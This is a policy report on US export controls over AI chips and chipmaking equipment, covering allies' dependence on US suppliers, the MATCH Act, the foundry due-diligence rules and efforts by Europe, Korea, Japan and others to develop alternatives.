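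Congress gave Australia and the United Kingdom firmer terms for military goods. The defense act for fiscal 2024 directed the State Department to exempt much of the three countries' trade in military goods and services from licensing, once both partners had export controls comparable to those of the US and offered a similar exemption in return. Australia tightened its law to qualify. The State Department certified both countries in August 2024, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. It covers approved companies and agencies and excludes a list of sensitive technologies.

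Under the statute, a president can't lawfully cancel the exemption alone while both countries meet its conditions. But officials judge whether the countries meet those conditions, and they can change the list of excluded technologies. The exemption also doesn't oblige any US company to sell, so an Australian buyer could still wait years for a product in short supply.

BIS made a parallel change for civilian and dual-use goods in April 2024, removing most of its license requirements for the same two countries. Nine months later, in the AI Diffusion Rule, it included both countries in a new worldwide license requirement for AI chips, with an exception for close allies. BIS made both changes by regulation and didn't need Congress for either.

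A treaty might be no stronger than a statute. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress, as Trump did from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Britain and Australia had defense trade treaties with the United States for more than a decade before the 2024 exemption, but companies rarely used them because they were cumbersome and covered too little. The main world trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, restricts export bans but has an exception for national security, and the United States maintains that each country decides for itself when that exception applies.

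Congress could write a similar exemption for AI chips. For example, it could bar BIS from requiring licenses for approved buyers in Japan and Germany as long as both governments controlled resale. These buyers currently need no license at home because BIS has not listed their countries, but BIS can add a country without asking Congress or giving notice.

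## The argument that licensing gives Washington power over every buyer

Critics of licensing worry more that Washington will bargain over licenses than that it will refuse them. If every large order needs a license, officials can ask for something in return each time, and the buyer has to take the request seriously even if officials nearly always approve. The most far-reaching version of this argument appears in Fudan University's analysis of the worldwide draft rule, which the administration withdrew in March 2026. According to that analysis, a country's ability to build critical digital infrastructure, or to train its own leading AI models, might depend on approval from the White House.

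A high approval rate doesn't disprove the critics' argument. The statistics count a license as approved whether officials asked for nothing or the company gave up a Chinese customer to get it. BIS's 85% approval rate in fiscal 2023, which covers goods of all kinds, could therefore reflect a lenient system or one in which applicants give in to officials' demands. Outsiders would need to know what applicants conceded to tell which, but the law keeps applications confidential.

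### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article in *International Security*. They argued that traffic in global networks tends to concentrate in a few hubs, because new members gain most by joining where most others already are. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and agencies able to use that authority. Their argument challenged the view of many scholars that trade would restrain governments because countries that need each other have reasons not to hurt each other.

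They describe two effects. The *panopticon effect*, named after a prison design that lets one guard watch every cell, is the power to see what passes through the hub. The *chokepoint effect* is the power to shut others out. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under US and EU pressure.

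Nvidia is the main hub of the chip trade, and the foreign direct product rule extends US law to chips made abroad. In *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a May 2025 law review article, Steinfeld counts eight versions of that rule, most written after 2018. He notes that BIS can apply them to particular companies or industries without asking Congress.

BIS learns a lot from a license application about the buyer's owners, customers and plans. It can also learn about orders that need no license, because suppliers must ask data centers how they check their customers and be able to show BIS the answers. Nvidia went further on 30 November, Eastland reports, when it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. A neocloud in Frankfurt may therefore have to reveal where its chips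 are even if it never applies for a license.

Officials could ask for much more. Fudan reads the March draft as requiring operators of medium-sized data centers to disclose who rented their computing power and even the architecture of the AI models. An operator would probably have lost its chips if it refused, and might have lost its customers' trust if it agreed. Some of this is inference, so it is a better guide to what officials could demand than to what the draft contained.

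Officials can sometimes deny a buyer chips by doing nothing. When an order needs a license, the chips can't ship until BIS approves it, and a missed deadline doesn't produce an automatic approval. BIS can therefore still block buyers after losing staff, although it is less able to monitor them. Most orders from Germany or Japan need no license, so those chips ship unless officials intervene.

### What a buyer will give up

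The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger analyze this kind of pressure in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). In simplified form, a buyer accepts a demand if:

V − C ≥ A

- *V* is the value of US supply to the buyer.
- *C* is the cost of meeting the demand.
- *A* is the value of the buyer's best alternative.

A buyer will therefore accept demands that cost it up to V − A. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company would earn $100 million a year with US chips and $40 million a year with the best alternative, so it will accept demands that cost it up to $60 million a year. If Washington wants it to end contracts with Chinese customers that bring in $50 million a year, the company will agree, because it would still earn $50 million with US chips, which is more than it would earn with the alternative.

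The company could also prepare for such demands by spending $60 million in advance, for example on adapting its software to other chips. This could raise the value of its alternative from $40 million to $80 million a year, and the company would then refuse any demand that cost more than $20 million. In a year when Washington made a demand, the company would lose only $20 million, either because it switched to the alternative or because Washington settled for less.

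The table shows the company's total profit over five years, ignoring interest. The number of demands is the number of years in which Washington asks for a concession costing $50 million.

| Demands in five years | Profit without preparing | Profit after preparing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $440 million | Don't prepare |
| 1 | $450 million | $420 million | Don't prepare |
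| 2 | $400 million | $400 million | Equal |
| 3 | $350 million | $380 million | Prepare |
| 5 | $250 million | $340 million | Prepare |

A company that expects one demand from Washington will tolerate it, but a company that expects three or more will build up its alternative. The most expensive demand it will accept then falls from $60 million to $20 million, which reduces Washington's power over it.

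Washington could get more in total by demanding smaller concessions. If it demanded concessions that cost the company $32 million every year, the company would gain nothing by preparing and would give up $160 million over five years. If Washington demanded $50 million every year, the company would prepare, and Washington could get no more than $20 million a year, or $100 million over the same period. But smaller demands work only if the company believes they will stay small, and BIS can change its terms at any time.

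Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger add that a powerful state can combine threats. If refusing a demand also meant losing access to US cloud software worth $25 million a year more to the company than any substitute, the company would accept demands of up to $85 million instead of $60 million. They also find that a supplier's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole market, so even a modest second source can make buyers a good deal more secure. But they warn that if many countries reduce their dependence separately, they can break up trade more than is good for any of them.

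The inequality treats the buyer as a single decision-maker, which is often unrealistic. A Thai company may want the chips, but its government would have to make the concession and may refuse terms the company would accept. Neither side knows *A* precisely, so Washington can ask for too much and lose the buyer.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has warned of one-sided dependency. In the example, the company loses $60 million a year if it can't get US chips, while Nvidia loses very little if it can sell them to someone else.

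China is the best-documented case of a buyer building alternatives. Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Chinese chipmakers also stocked up on foreign equipment while they could, and their share of equipment sales at the Dutch company ASML rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. This is only weak evidence about how allies would behave, because China faced outright bans and few allies could afford a comparable effort.

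### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The 18-day suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 involved AI models, not chips, but it showed how quickly Washington can cut off foreign users. The Commerce Department acted by private letter, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the action the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

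The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, but kept its other models available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that the weakness was minor.

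No public account mentions consultation with allied governments. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that the European Commission was still assessing the practical impact days later, which suggests that it had no warning. The Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

The department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic promised to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Washington obtained this concession from a US company. Foreign users had no part in the negotiation and had to wait for its outcome.

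European researchers disagreed about the lesson. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop its own models, which would raise *A* in the inequality above. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with the best US models and preferred to secure access through contracts tied to data center investment and backed by credible trade threats. European companies mostly still put performance ahead of sovereignty, according to Francesca Musiani of the French research center CNRS, whom Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes. They apparently still prefer US suppliers to the alternatives, even though those suppliers could cut off access overnight.

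The method matters to chip buyers because BIS can also restrict chip sales by private letter. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before BIS published its first rules on those chips.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would use US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods to change allied policy. It concerns chipmaking machines, mainly those that print circuit patterns with deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. These machines are a generation older than ASML's best, but Chinese factories use them to make AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend.

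The bill would ban exports of these machines to anywhere in China and restrict sales, parts and servicing for all factories of five Chinese companies, including Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), the sponsors' reason for naming whole companies is that a Chinese chipmaker could otherwise buy machines for an older factory and later move them to an advanced one.

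The Netherlands and Japan, home to ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, would have to adopt equivalent limits. The Senate version gives them 150 days, which officials can extend by up to 90. If they missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would impose the limits itself, but only once diplomacy was exhausted and further delay would materially undermine US security, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The House version allows 240 days and would not let the administration accept allied rules with a weaker effect, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* by Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that opposes the bill.

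The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act because it regards decisions about its exports as its own. It already requires licenses for some of these machines and prefers to judge exports case by case, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on stopping the bill.

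ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, so the loss would equal nearly three-quarters of its business there.

Germany has objected too, because its own industry would suffer, according to Freedom Bunker. Germany's Zeiss, for example, makes the optics in ASML's machines. Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, and other critics argue that selective enforcement could erode Europe's trust in US-led technology policy. His Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis complains that Washington wants to stop European machine sales while letting US companies sell AI chips to China. The complaint has some merit, since the US government approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China in the six months to May 2026, though Nvidia has since stopped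 selling its H200 there.

Both sides expect China to build its own machines but disagree about what would speed this up. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the bill, says Beijing will use ASML's machines to build up its industry and then push ASML out of the market. Dassen says a cutoff would make Chinese rivals develop faster. The growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2021 doesn't show which side is right, because China was buying more foreign machines and facing tighter controls at the same time.

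Earlier US pressure on the Netherlands worked. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China after heavy US lobbying. BIS later began requiring US licenses for two of ASML's older models. In September 2024 ASML announced that Dutch officials would take over this licensing because the Dutch government had updated its own controls, which gave Washington the policy it wanted and let it leave enforcement to the Dutch.

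In early December 2026, the MATCH Act was close to passing as one of three chip bills in the pending defense package. Eastland reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to include the bills. If the president signed the package at the end of December, 150 days would end at the end of May 2027, and 240 days at the end of August.

Negotiators had softened a provision that would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The companies would instead need US permission. This is better for ASML than a ban, but whenever one of those machines needed repair, Washington would decide whether to allow it and might ask for something in return.

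The MATCH Act supports the critics' claim that Washington uses its legal reach to change allied policy. It is weaker evidence about chip licensing, because nobody has threatened to withhold AI chips from the Netherlands or Japan if they refuse. It would also give officials less room to bargain, since they would have to act by Congress's deadline. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* opposes it for that reason, arguing that President Trump would have fewer concessions to offer in return for Dutch cooperation.

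### Is every transaction a chance to bargain?

Defenders of licensing reply that most orders from close allies need no license under the current rule, that the administration withdrew its draft worldwide rule, and that every government that supplies such goods controls them. Japan, for example, has restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own control list in June 2025, and China began requiring licenses for exports of several rare earth metals in April 2025.

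Other governments also license exports, so licensing isn't unusual or hostile in itself. But the Dutch government mainly licenses machines that leave the Netherlands, while Washington can require a license for a chip shipped from Taiwan to Thailand. Protests may have helped to stop the draft, but the law that allowed officials to write it hasn't changed, so its withdrawal is only partly reassuring.

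The first reply is the strongest because it concerns the orders themselves. The table shows how much power US officials have over four kinds of order as of December 2026.

| Buyer and site | What officials can see | If officials do nothing | How officials could stop the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan, no Chinese customers | The supplier's customer checks, on request | The chips ship | Change the rules or restrict the buyer or supplier individually |
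| Japanese company in Japan, Chinese customers above the threshold | A full application | The chips don't ship | Refuse the license |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | A full application | The chips don't ship | Refuse the license |
| Microsoft in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | Monthly reports | The chips ship | Withdraw the exemption, or restrict the buyer or supplier individually |

"Every transaction" therefore misdescribes the current rules. It is nearly accurate for locally owned data centers in the roughly 45 listed places, apart from those with an exemption, and for any data center abroad that provides Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold. Even in these cases, a license can cover several deliveries over four years, so a buyer doesn't have to negotiate over every shipment.

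Washington can also have the power to ask for commitments without using it. In the Gulf, it obtained commitments on security, China and investment before it approved chips. No license decision is public yet for Malaysia, Thailand and the other newly listed countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials will ask for more than security measures. G42 in the Emirates falls between these groups. It receives chips without a license today, but the exemption will expire in April 2027 unless BIS acts.

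Washington does not yet have the power that critics describe over buyers in close allied countries, but it could acquire it quickly. BIS would have to require a license for an ordinary order from Osaka before it could bargain over it. It could do so publicly by adding Japan to the country list, which would anger every Japanese buyer at once. Or, if it saw a risk that the chips would reach a prohibited use, it could write privately to the supplier, and the buyer might learn of the problem only when its delivery failed to arrive.

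## Whether buyers can turn to other suppliers

Nearly every buyer outside China that wants a top AI chip buys a US design, and the few competing chips are mostly made in factories that are also subject to US law. US allies have been in a similar position twice before, with nuclear fuel in the 1970s and commercial satellites after 1999. Both times, some of them developed an alternative, which took five to nine years.

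### Nuclear fuel in the 1970s

Most reactors need enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split isotope than natural uranium does. In the early 1970s the United States did nearly all the enrichment for reactors outside the communist countries. In mid-1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US plants, stopped taking new orders because it had already sold their full capacity. Some foreign utilities that had wanted firm contracts got only conditional ones.

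The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then changed the terms for existing customers by requiring the US government to renegotiate its agreements. Under the new terms, for example, a customer would need US consent before reprocessing used fuel of US origin. The European Community was slow to agree, and US presidents used yearly waivers to keep deliveries to it going until a new agreement took effect in 1996. India had a 30-year supply agreement from 1963 for its Tarapur power station, but US deliveries stopped, and France took over as supplier in the early 1980s.

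Europe had two uranium enrichment projects of its own. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded Urenco, which used centrifuges, under a 1970 treaty. France had set up Eurodif with several partners in 1973. Eurodif's plant in southern France began production in 1979 and reached full capacity in 1982, enough for about 90 large reactors. Urenco grew more slowly but now has about 30% of the world's enrichment capacity. By the mid-1980s the US share of the market outside the communist countries had fallen to roughly half.

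Both projects began before the United States stopped taking orders, but that decision and the 1978 law each gave European utilities a good reason to sign up. Relying on the new suppliers also carried political risk. Iran lent $1 billion for Eurodif's plant and held an indirect 10% stake, but after the 1979 revolution it never received any enriched uranium.

AI chips are harder to replace than enriched uranium in three ways. A reactor can use uranium from any enricher that meets the specification, but data center operators often have to rewrite software when they change chips. Eurodif's plant ran for 33 years on much the same technology, while a chip that matched the H100 today would be four years behind. The Europeans also owned their enrichment technology, so the US government couldn't require a license just because Eurodif had enriched the fuel.

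### Satellites without US parts

In March 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Two US companies had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress feared that the advice would improve China's missiles. After that, a European manufacturer that used a controlled US part in a satellite needed State Department approval to export it, and had little chance of getting approval for a launch from China.

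US companies' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from a little over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the mid-2000s, according to industry figures. The French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space began selling "ITAR-free" satellites, which had no controlled US parts. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in July 2007, eight years after the US export rules changed.

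The satellites turned out to contain controlled US parts. In 2013 the US component maker Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty for export violations, some involving parts that had ended up in Thales Alenia's "ITAR-free" satellites. Thales Alenia gave up the product line.

People still disagree about how much of the decline the rules caused. Industry groups blamed ITAR, but US companies had just built the large Iridium and Globalstar satellite networks, which raised their share before 1999. The telecom crash then cut orders, and a weak euro made European satellites cheaper until 2002. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, US space companies estimated that they had lost about $1 billion in sales over four years because of export controls. That is modest for an industry that earned several billion dollars a year, though companies can't easily count the customers who never asked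 for an offer. The US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules in November 2014, more than 15 years after moving them out.

Thales Alenia could try to avoid ITAR by replacing parts. AI chips are usually tied to the United States through the software and machines used to make them, so a designer can't remove that link by choosing different components. The market for AI chips is also much larger. Operators ordered only about 20 large satellites a year, while one data center may need tens of thousands of chips.

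### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei is the most obvious alternative to Nvidia because it designs AI chips, builds servers around them and writes the software. The table compares several non-US chips with Nvidia's, using TPP calculated from the designers' published speeds.

| Chip | Designer | TPP | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia, United States | 15,832 | 100% |
| B300 | Nvidia, United States | About 54,000 | 341% |
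| Ascend 910C | Huawei, China | About 12,000 | 76% |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei, China | About 8,000 | 51% |
| Rebel-Quad | Rebellions, South Korea | About 16,400 | 103% |
| RNGD | FuriosaAI, South Korea | About 4,100 | 26% |

The B300's score is based on its speed on 4-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers it would score about 36,000, still three times the 910C's score. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910C chips and outperforms a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s on 16-bit arithmetic, but it uses roughly four times as much power. A country with cheap electricity might accept that, but Singapore, which rations power for data centers, probably wouldn't.

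Huawei's limited output is a bigger problem. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Together they would have the TPP of about 134,000 B300s. In November 2026, the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). If those chips are as fast as the B300, the approval covers more than twice the computing power of Huawei's planned output for the year. Chinese companies also want Huawei's chips, so most of the chips are likely to stay in China.

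Most AI developers are used to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Huawei has an equivalent, CANN, and supports PyTorch, so a developer can often move ordinary code with few changes. Code tuned for Nvidia's chips takes much more work to move. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia's for training. In January 2026 another Chinese developer, Zhipu, announced that it had trained an image model entirely on Ascend chips. Training on them is evidently possible, but a foreign buyer with no Huawei engineers nearby would probably find it difficult at first.

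Buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips also face a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using the chips could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with US technology and without the required license. BIS first said the risk applied "anywhere in the world" and then removed those words from its announcement, but it kept the guidance, which is based on the ban on using illegally exported items.

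BIS had some evidence for its suspicion. Reuters' *U.S. Ordered TSMC to Halt Shipments to China of Chips* (2024) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which needed a license to supply Huawei. Reuters couldn't establish how the chip got there, but TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose chip matched it. The Commerce Department then ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping certain AI chips to Chinese customers, starting within days.

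Malaysia's experience shows that buying Huawei's chips can be sensitive. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of the company's Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later without explaining why. A government that also wants Nvidia's chips could lose more in its relations with Washington than it gains from buying Huawei's.

### Designs from Europe, South Korea, Japan and India

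South Korea is furthest along in developing alternatives. Samsung makes the Rebel-Quad, which on paper is about as fast as an H100. FuriosaAI's RNGD is meant for running models, not training them, and uses about a quarter of an H100's power. FuriosaAI received its first 4,000 mass-produced RNGD chips in January 2026, while Nvidia sells millions of chips a year. In October 2025 Nvidia and South Korea announced plans for more than 260,000 Nvidia chips for the Korean government and companies, so even a country with its own chip designers and factories relies on US designs for its largest projects.

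Japan has invested mainly in manufacturing. In April 2026 its government approved about $4 billion more for Rapidus, a company that plans to mass-produce 2-nanometer chips from 2027 (smaller numbers denote newer generations of the manufacturing process). A Japanese factory would protect buyers against a crisis in Taiwan but not against US export controls, because Rapidus bases its process on technology from IBM. Japan's next national supercomputer, FugakuNEXT, will combine Fujitsu's general-purpose processors with Nvidia's AI chips.

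India is further behind. The factory that Tata Electronics is building in Gujarat will make 28-nanometer and older generations of chips, which suit cars and appliances but not leading AI models. In early 2025 the government said India might have its own AI processor within three to five years. Until then, the data centers in its national AI program will have to rely mainly on US chips.

Europe has a few chip designers, but none sells large numbers of chips for training AI models. France's SiPearl, founded in 2019, finished designing its first processor in 2025. It is a general-purpose processor for supercomputers, and TSMC makes it. Britain's Graphcore designed AI chips that competed with Nvidia's but struggled to sell them, and Japan's SoftBank bought the company in 2024.

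UA.News reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen attributed Europe's dependence to its limited capacity to design and make AI chips. Bart Groothuis, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the EU's latest chip plan, said "We have no alternative," according to a Politico report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. He said that US companies almost completely dominate chip design and called Nvidia's position a "bizarre" monopoly, but he also thought the market was fairly easy to enter and that Europe had the knowledge to do better.

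SiPearl took six years from its founding to finish a design, which suggests that Groothuis is too optimistic about new suppliers entering the market. A company can design a chip without owning a factory, as Nvidia does, but it still needs production capacity at TSMC, high-bandwidth memory and software that developers want to use. Graphcore did not succeed even with a working chip and several hundred million dollars from investors.

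### The EU's programs

The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The EU's auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission itself expected only 11.7%. The most advanced new factory from the first wave of projects, TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, will make chips at 12 nanometers and above, mainly for cars and industry.

In June 2026 the European Commission presented a new chip plan. According to Știrile ProTV, the plan describes the EU as almost wholly dependent on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips and proposes an advanced factory in the EU as a top-priority project. CIO Dive describes the wider European Technological Sovereignty Package, released the same month, as a bid to curb reliance on US tech companies.

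The EU's program for computing power takes the opposite approach. In late July the Commission launched a €30 billion project for seven very large AI computing centers and selected Nvidia and two other US companies to secure uninterrupted access to the hardware. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, cost €100,000, the whole €30 billion would buy about 300,000 chips, roughly as many as the United States approved for Qatar.

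The two programs are more compatible than they look, because a factory that the EU approves in 2027 might not produce its first AI chips until the early 2030s, and European developers need computing power before then. But more engineers will learn Nvidia's software at each center that opens with Nvidia's chips, so a European chip will be harder to sell when it arrives.

### Why a foreign design may still need US permission

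Suppose a Thai bank orders FuriosaAI's RNGD instead of an Nvidia chip. A Korean company designed the RNGD and a Taiwanese factory makes it, but the factory uses US technology, so the foreign direct product rule can cover the chip. If it does, the bank's supplier may need a license, depending on how powerful the chip is.

A data center chip comes under the strictest control, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. It also does so with a TPP of only 1,600 if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. The RNGD scores 4,096 and has an area of 653 square millimeters:

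4,096 ÷ 653 = 6.27

On those published figures, the RNGD meets the second test, so the bank's supplier needs a US license for it, just as it would for an H100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls chips at the factory. After the discovery in Huawei's processor, it wanted to stop designers from lying to factories about what a chip was for. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that most logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below are controlled AI chips for data centers unless they can show otherwise. The same applies to companies that package and test chips.

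Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describe how a factory could overcome the presumption:

- The designer is "approved", meaning that BIS has put it on a list, or "authorized", meaning that it meets certain general conditions. It also has to provide a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip is below the performance limits.
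- The factory packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer transistors than a set limit.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the transistor count.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이형두, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. Small designers that BIS hadn't approved mostly relied on transistor counts. BIS has approved 24 packaging companies worldwide, six of them Korean, to make these counts.

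### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the exits

Some designers can no longer use either transistor count. Morrison Foerster explains that this depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. 이형두 lists the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and the five that BIS added in November. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia and splitting an AI chip into pieces that each stay below the transistor limit.

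A Malaysian startup that designs a camera chip with 2 billion transistors at 12 nanometers, for example, could previously have relied on TSMC's transistor count. Now it has to get onto BIS's list of approved designers, or the factory has to obtain a license. The startup has to wait for US approval even though its chip can't train a large AI model.

TSMC quickly told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtained a US license, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese designers will generally have to use 28- and 40-nanometer processes without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Some were still using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until 19 November. They now have to compete with Huawei for the limited advanced capacity of Chinese factories, which makes exports of Chinese AI chips even less likely.

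TSMC may also have held some shipments to designers outside China while it checked for compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. A source warned of delays for chips in phones and cars. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC hasn't confirmed the pause and that nobody has said how many shipments it covered. If TSMC was only checking documents, most of these deliveries should resume soon.

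| Designer | Can it be "authorized"? | Can the factory rely on a transistor count? |
|---|---|---|
| Korean, Japanese or French | Yes | Yes |
| Indian | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian | No, needs individual approval | No |
| Chinese | No, needs individual approval | No |
| Israeli | No, needs individual approval | Unclear |

The table assumes the designer has no foreign parent and meets the other conditions. No mainland Chinese designer is on the approved list, which includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek.

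### Israel's designers

Holland & Knight explain that a designer can be "authorized" only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5. Israel is in A:6, so factories need a license for controlled chips from any Israeli designer that BIS hasn't approved.

The effect on smaller Israeli chips is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change applies to designers in places that need a license for AI chips, and Israel isn't one of them. But The Vanguard USA, citing the explanation published with the rule, lists the affected country groups as D:1, D:4 and D:5 without mentioning exceptions, and Israel is in D:4. An Israeli designer with a small chip would need legal advice to know which description applies.

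Buyers in Israel are in a far better position than chip designers there. The Wall Street Journal reports that at the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced that its partners planned to install more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions*, published when the AI Diffusion Rule put the country in its middle tier, pointed out that Nvidia and Intel also develop some of their processors there. AI chips that engineers in Israel design for Nvidia face no difficulty at the factory because Nvidia is an approved designer, but if those engineers start their own company, TSMC may need a US license to deliver its first chip.

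The rule discourages the kind of company that might one day give buyers an alternative to Nvidia. This effect is probably unintended, and BIS could fix it by approving Israeli companies or changing the definition after the comment period.

### "Sovereign AI" from US companies

Governments that can't replace US chips often try to gain control over how they use them. Many companies now sell "sovereign AI" for this purpose. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026), a Stanford study published in July, examines whether these products reduce dependence.

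The researchers reviewed public announcements and news reports about Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and counted only projects that met fixed definitions. An Nvidia project, for example, had to be called an "AI factory", so an ordinary cluster of Nvidia chips didn't count. They also looked at a selection of smaller companies around the world that use the language of sovereignty.

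Meinhardt and colleagues found Nvidia AI factories in 25 countries, from Ecuador to Vietnam, and 18 projects under OpenAI's program for foreign governments. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. In a typical AI factory, a national telecom company runs Nvidia's chips and keeps the data in the country. The customer gains control over its data and daily operations, and some local developers get access to AI chips for the first time. But Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. If a country adopts Nvidia's chips, network and software together, switching to a competitor later will be expensive.

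The smaller companies all still relied on foreign suppliers for something important, such as Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories or US models. Sovereign Australia AI, for instance, uses Nvidia's chips. These companies use "sovereign" to describe where a system runs and under whose law, more than who made its parts.

The study covers companies its researchers chose and relies on public information, so its "often" isn't a measured frequency, and it couldn't compare a country's dependence before and after a contract. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the four researchers, James Landay, is a consultant to Google. But the main finding is unflattering to those companies, so the funding is a weak reason to doubt it.

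The cloud products they describe also differ widely in how well they would survive a dispute with Washington. If Microsoft runs the service, a US order to Microsoft can stop it. If a French company runs it on Microsoft's technology, US authorities have less power over the data, but the service still needs Microsoft's updates. A system with no connection to the provider can keep running after a cutoff, at least until its parts fail, which is why such systems appeal to armed forces and intelligence agencies.

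Meinhardt and colleagues advise governments to treat dependence as something to manage, and recommend openly released models that a buyer can run and adapt on its own machines. Such models help against a cutoff like the suspension of Claude Fable 5, but only if the buyer can get chips to run them on.

### Which countries could replace what

No country except the United States and perhaps China comes close to having every part of the AI supply chain. In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Brause and Mulani rated 12 countries and blocs on their control of AI and their ability to withstand shocks. They rated only the United States and China as fully sovereign. South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were partly sovereign, and Israel and Singapore were among those still largely dependent. The Gulf states' rating must owe a lot to their energy and money, since their best chips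 come from the United States.

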